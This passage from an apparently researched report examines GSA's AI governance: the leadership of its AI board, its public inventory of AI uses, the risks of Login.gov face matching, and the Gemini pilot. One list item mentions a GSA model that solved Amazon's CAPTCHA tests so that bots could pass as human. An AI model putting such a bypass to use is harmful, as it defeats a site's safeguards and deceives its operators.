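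The committee's duties still include "developing a risk rubric", a task GSA assigned to the Safety Team in 2024. If the wording is current, GSA has gone two years without finishing the rubric. But the wording may just as well be outdated, because the same sentence ends with "identifying all rights and safety", which appears to be left over from the categories that OMB abolished in April 2025.

### Who chairs the board, and who is CAIO?

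GSA's documents are inconsistent about who leads the board. In the strategy, Whitman writes that the CAIO chairs both the board and the Safety Team, but then describes the chief data officer and the deputy administrator as the board's co-chairs. The compliance plan lists the deputy administrator as chair and the CAIO as co-chair. Directive 2185.1B makes the CAIO chair of both bodies but later lists the CAIO as the board's co-chair.

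The plan's version is probably the right one, because OMB wants an agency's second-in-command to chair the board and GSA had the same arrangement in 2024. The choice of chair matters most for high-impact uses, since the board makes the final decision on them. The CAIO leads the earlier review, so having the deputy administrator as chair means that a different person leads the final stage.

The deputy administrator's post has changed hands often. Stephen Ehikian held it from January 2025 while also serving as acting administrator, and in March he delegated the deputy's duties to Michael Lynch, then his senior adviser. Ehikian took them back in July, when Michael Rigas became acting administrator, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Michael Lynch becomes GSA deputy administrator again* (2026). In early September Ehikian told staff he was leaving, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA deputy Stephen Ehikian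 to depart post* (2025), so GSA published its plan just as the board's chair was preparing to leave.

Lynch became deputy administrator in his own right on 20 January 2026. GSA (2026) announced that his duties included championing the agency's AI strategy. *GSA is losing a key digital modernization leader* (Konkel, 2026) reported his departure on 30 September. The chair goes with the post, so it should pass to the next deputy administrator or to whoever takes on the duties in the meantime. GSA's October page does not identify that person.

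The page does not name the Chief AI Officer either. Whitman is very probably still in the job, since GSA kept his name on the strategy when it updated the page in May 2026 and nothing in the October changes suggests a new appointment. If so, he has held the post for three years under two presidents, and he is the only one of the board's two leaders whose identity is reasonably clear.

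## What the public inventory of AI uses shows

The CAIO is responsible for keeping GSA's public inventory of its AI uses. President Trump first ordered agencies to compile such inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. OMB sets the details each year.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers the latest round of inventories. Agencies had to report every AI use in development, in a pilot, in operation or newly retired, including any they were unsure about. National security systems and most basic and applied research were exempt. The lists were due at OMB on 22 December 2025 and on agencies' websites on 28 January 2026. Agencies could withhold details that the law protects from disclosure, but they could not withhold information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

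OMB also let agencies report 20 common uses of AI, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, once for the whole agency. A high-impact use always needs its own entry.

### How GSA finds its AI

Every year the CAIO asks all GSA offices to report their current and planned AI systems, large or small, on a standard template. Offices may not recognize or report all the AI they use, so the CAIO also looks for unreported AI in three existing GSA processes: security approvals (authorizations to operate), the chief information officer's reviews of IT purchases, and requests for new software. If an office buys a tool that ranks suppliers by risk and leaves it off the template, the purchase review or the security approval should reveal it.

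These checks work best on new AI products and less well when a vendor adds an AI feature to software that GSA approved years ago. Whitman writes that such additions require a new authorization, but someone at GSA has to notice the feature first.

In its compliance plan, GSA calls its AI inventory "comprehensive and complete" and says it has found no AI uses exempt from listing.

### Recounting the two lists

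The web version of GSA's *AI use case inventory* from 16 December 2024 has 23 entries. The 2025 list, which GSA last updated on 28 April 2026, has 49. OMB renamed the stages between the two, so the rows below match only roughly.

| Stage | December 2024 | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or in development | 10 | 29 |
| In testing or a pilot | 6 | 3 |
| In operation | 0 | 17 |
| Retired | 7 | 0 |
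| Total | 23 | 49 |

GSA surely had some AI in operation in December 2024. It had opened Login.gov's face matching to other agencies two months earlier, and it was already checking the results of its solicitation review tool by hand every month. It listed both under "implementation and assessment", which the federal guidance defined as a testing stage, so part of the rise from 0 to 17 comes from a change of labels.

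The 2024 total also differs between sources. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), which combines the agencies' lists, gives GSA 24 uses, while GSA's web page lists 23. Both include one rights-impacting or safety-impacting use, Login.gov. GSA may have sent OMB an entry that it never added to the page.

Of the 16 entries that were not retired in 2024, nine reappear in 2025 under much the same name. A tenth, a pilot that used AI to fit a tenant's needs into a floor plan, seems to continue under a longer title. The other six are missing from the 2025 web table:

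- forecasts of government air travel purchases
- a forecast of which contracts might exceed their spending ceilings
- a classifier for spending categories
- a tool for sorting leasing documents
- a tool for sorting comments from users of USA.gov
- a model that solved Amazon's CAPTCHA tests, so that GSA's automated software could get past a check meant to block bots

OMB requires an agency to list a discontinued use as retired for one more year. GSA may have dropped some of the six because they no longer met the criteria for inclusion, or merged them into other entries. The table doesn't show whether GSA still runs software that passes for a human on a vendor's website.

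The lists also show that GSA was not yet using AI to route IT tickets. In 2024, staff were still re-routing them by hand, and the 2025 list gives the tool's status as pre-deployment. Whitman's strategy gives ticket routing as an example of AI "currently in use or planned", without specifying which.

### From forecasts to chatbots

Most of the 2024 tools predicted a number or sorted things into categories. Only two entries clearly involved an LLM: the Gemini pilot and a plan to let security analysts search GSA's logs with one. By 2025, generative AI was the largest category, with 19 of the 49 entries. Another 18 were natural language processing, the broader field of software that handles text. The remaining entries were six for conventional machine learning, four for computer vision, one for an AI agent and one for "other".

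The count of 19 is probably too low. GSA's Public Buildings Service has two chatbots, one for questions about its leasing guide and one for questions about pricing policy. Both use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and an LLM writes an answer from them. But GSA classifies the leasing chatbot as generative AI and the pricing chatbot as natural language processing.

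Chatbots of this kind make up much of the new list. GSA's lawyers want one to find old legal opinions, and the finance office wants one to answer routine questions. Other tools would automate purchasing paperwork. Entering the data for one contract takes 45 minutes to an hour, and GSA hopes to cut that time by 80%.

Much of this is still planned. Of the 19 generative AI entries, 12 are in pre-deployment, one is a pilot and six are in operation, including GSAi and USAi. Most of the AI that GSA runs is still of older kinds. The log-search plan even shifted to an older kind, as the 2025 entry with the same name describes decision trees that rank threats and does not mention an LLM.

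GSA cites staff losses as part of the reason for two AI tools in the inventory. One finds prohibited products in its online store ("staffing reductions"), and the other writes auction descriptions from photos ("personnel losses"). Both are in pre-deployment, so the entries are evidence of GSA's motives but don't yet show AI doing the work of people who left. They suggest that "drudge reduction" is an incomplete account of what GSA wants from AI.

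### Login.gov's face matching

Login.gov is the most sensitive system on either list. It has more than 100 million user accounts and serves 54 agencies and states, according to its *Program Roadmap* (2025). To verify their identity remotely, users upload a photo of an identity document and take a selfie. The software checks that the document looks genuine, that the selfie shows a live person rather than a picture of one, and that the two faces match.

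GSA added face matching to Login.gov to meet a federal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for proving identity online. GAO found that 12 of the agencies using Login.gov considered its failure to meet NIST's guidelines a problem. GSA began piloting face matching with a handful of agencies in 2024, using a commercial product that NIST had evaluated, according to FedTech (2024). Government Executive's *GSA's Login to offer face recognition to customer agencies* (2024) reports that GSA then offered face matching as an option to all client agencies.

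The software can accept an impostor or reject the right person. A false rejection can delay someone's benefits, and GSA knew early on that such errors might affect some groups more than others. Biometric Update's *GSA finds ‘bias’ in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment* describes GSA tests in which major commercial products wrongly rejected Black users disproportionately often. GSA declined to use the technology until someone fixed the problem. The product it later chose may well be better, but neither inventory gives error rates for any group.

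Privacy is the other main risk. GAO found that Login.gov shares personal data with several outside vendors to check identities. MeriTalk reported that GSA says it compares the selfie only with the photo on the user's document, never with a database of faces, and uses the images for nothing else.

Several safeguards are on the public record. An outside body, Kantara, certified the service against the NIST standard in September 2024. Biometric Update reports that GSA kept its other ways of verifying identity, so at least some people have an alternative to the face match. GSA (2026) has published a privacy impact assessment, which explains what personal information Login.gov collects. Whitman mentions human review and continuous monitoring in his strategy but gives no results. These sources do not establish whether GSA has completed the separate AI impact assessment, or how a person can contest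 a failed match.

OMB asks agencies about these points, but only for high-impact uses in operation. Whitman's strategy classifies face matching as high-impact, but GSA seems to have reported no high-impact uses to OMB. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party copy of OMB's combined 2025 data, lists 12 agencies that together have 443 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, and GSA is not one of them. A companion list, AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, includes one high-impact use at the Labor Department and one at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which account for the other two.

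GSA may have made a clerical error or left the field blank. Or it may have decided that face matching is not the "principal basis" for any decision, since a person who fails the match may be able to verify their identity another way. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that many agencies used the "principal basis" test to exclude systems that OMB presumes to be high-impact, and that some removed the high-impact label around the April 2026 deadline for safeguards.

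Other agencies classify similar systems as high-impact. The Social Security Administration does so for the identity checks it buys from ID.me, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services does so for its own one-to-one face comparison. GSA would have to justify an exception by the quality of its alternatives.

### Gemini for Workspace

Gemini for Workspace builds Google's LLM into the email, documents and meetings that GSA staff already use. GSA's plan in the 2024 inventory was a 90-day pilot with 200 users, who could use it only for non-sensitive work with public information, but about 250 employees took part.

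The 2025 inventory lists Gemini as in operation. The entry describes a "production implementation" for drafting, data analysis and automating routine work. It gives no number of users, no results from the pilot and no rule on what data staff may use.

The missing rule on data is the most important of these. GSA wanted the pilot to cover features such as automatic meeting summaries, but it limited the pilot to public information, and few internal meetings involve only that. The pilot could show whether staff liked the tool and found it useful for public material, but not much about the risks of giving an LLM access to a contracting officer's mailbox. GSA has probably relaxed the limit since, because a tool built into internal email is of little use if it can't access that email, but the entry doesn't confirm this.

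### What an outsider can check

The 2024 web table had a column for whether each use affected rights or safety. The 2025 table lists only each use's name, purpose, topic, type of AI and stage, so readers can't use it to compare the risk of Login.gov with that of a tool that suggests auction items.

GSA also offers a downloadable version. OMB requires the public file to include every field that an agency can release, such as whether the use is high-impact, who supplied it, whether it has an authorization to operate and whether it involves personal information. GSA's file probably leaves most of these out, because GSA lists its size as 28 KB, which is roughly the size of the web table's text alone. The size was the same in early April 2026, just before the deadline for safeguards, so GSA doesn't seem to have added much about safeguards later that month. A second file, for common commercial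 uses, is 2 KB, about as long as OMB's list of the 20 uses.

One row of the table covers all "Tier 1" uses, which Whitman defines as what employees do with the general chatbot. GSA's privacy assessment for USAi explains that the AI Oversight Committee approved general uses, such as drafting letters and summarizing documents, as a group. Listing every letter drafted with a chatbot would be pointless. But a manager who pastes in ten job applications and asks for a ranking is using the chatbot much like software that scores applicants. If the manager relies on the ranking, that use is high-impact and needs its own entry, which will exist only if someone reports it.

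The row is also hard to reconcile with the privacy assessment. The row describes staff exploring AI "with non-sensitive information", but the assessment allows for incidental personal details such as email addresses.

Category taxonomy refinement, a tool that helps sort government purchases, is listed as "retired" in the 2024 inventory and "deployed" in the 2025 one. GSA may have revived it, but a mix-up with a separate spending classifier seems more likely. That classifier was live in 2024 and is missing from the 2025 list, and the new description of "refinement" fits it better. A permanent identification number for each use would settle the question, but OMB lets agencies omit those numbers from the public version.

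GSA's claim of completeness still deserves some credit. The agency lists Gemini and the ticket router separately, although OMB would have let it report such common uses collectively. It also lists small tools, such as one for searching old civil rights decisions, and many tools not yet in use. The claim is mainly about GSA's internal inventory, which Whitman says also records funding, data needs and risk, so GSA may well know much more about its AI than it publishes. The evidence against the claim is the six missing entries and the mismatch with OMB's 2024 total.

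### GSA and the rest of the government

Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, of which 445, or 12%, were high-impact. FedScoop puts the growth at nearly 70%, from 2,133 the year before. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 105% because it starts from an earlier 2024 count of 1,757. GSA's total roughly doubled, from 24 to 49.

These growth rates reflect both new uses and better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it started to include research projects. At GSA, some of the growth comes from new uses, since GSAi and USAi did not exist in 2024.

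Other agencies' lists have gaps too. In AI Analytics' copy of the data, the answer for each safeguard is left blank for about 70% of the high-impact uses, and only 16 have an established appeal process. Some of those blanks are legitimate, because OMB requires the answers only once a use is fully deployed.

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) covers GSA and 11 other agencies. It reports two generative AI uses at GSA in 2024 and no AI uses of any kind in 2023. The zero is hard to believe, since a year later GSA listed seven tools as already retired. GAO used figures that agencies had reported to OMB and warned that the data contained duplicates and empty fields.

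GSA officials told GAO that they had trouble getting the money and technical resources for generative AI, and that the technology might change faster than they could update their rules. They also reported delays in buying AI products while vendors waited for approval from FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. GSA runs FedRAMP and has since started a faster review for AI tools. In July 2025, GAO reported that GSA still limited its use of commercial generative AI to public information.

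GAO recommended in December 2023 that GSA and 14 other agencies correct their inventories and add the information that federal guidance required. As of July 2025, GSA had not done enough for GAO to close the recommendation.
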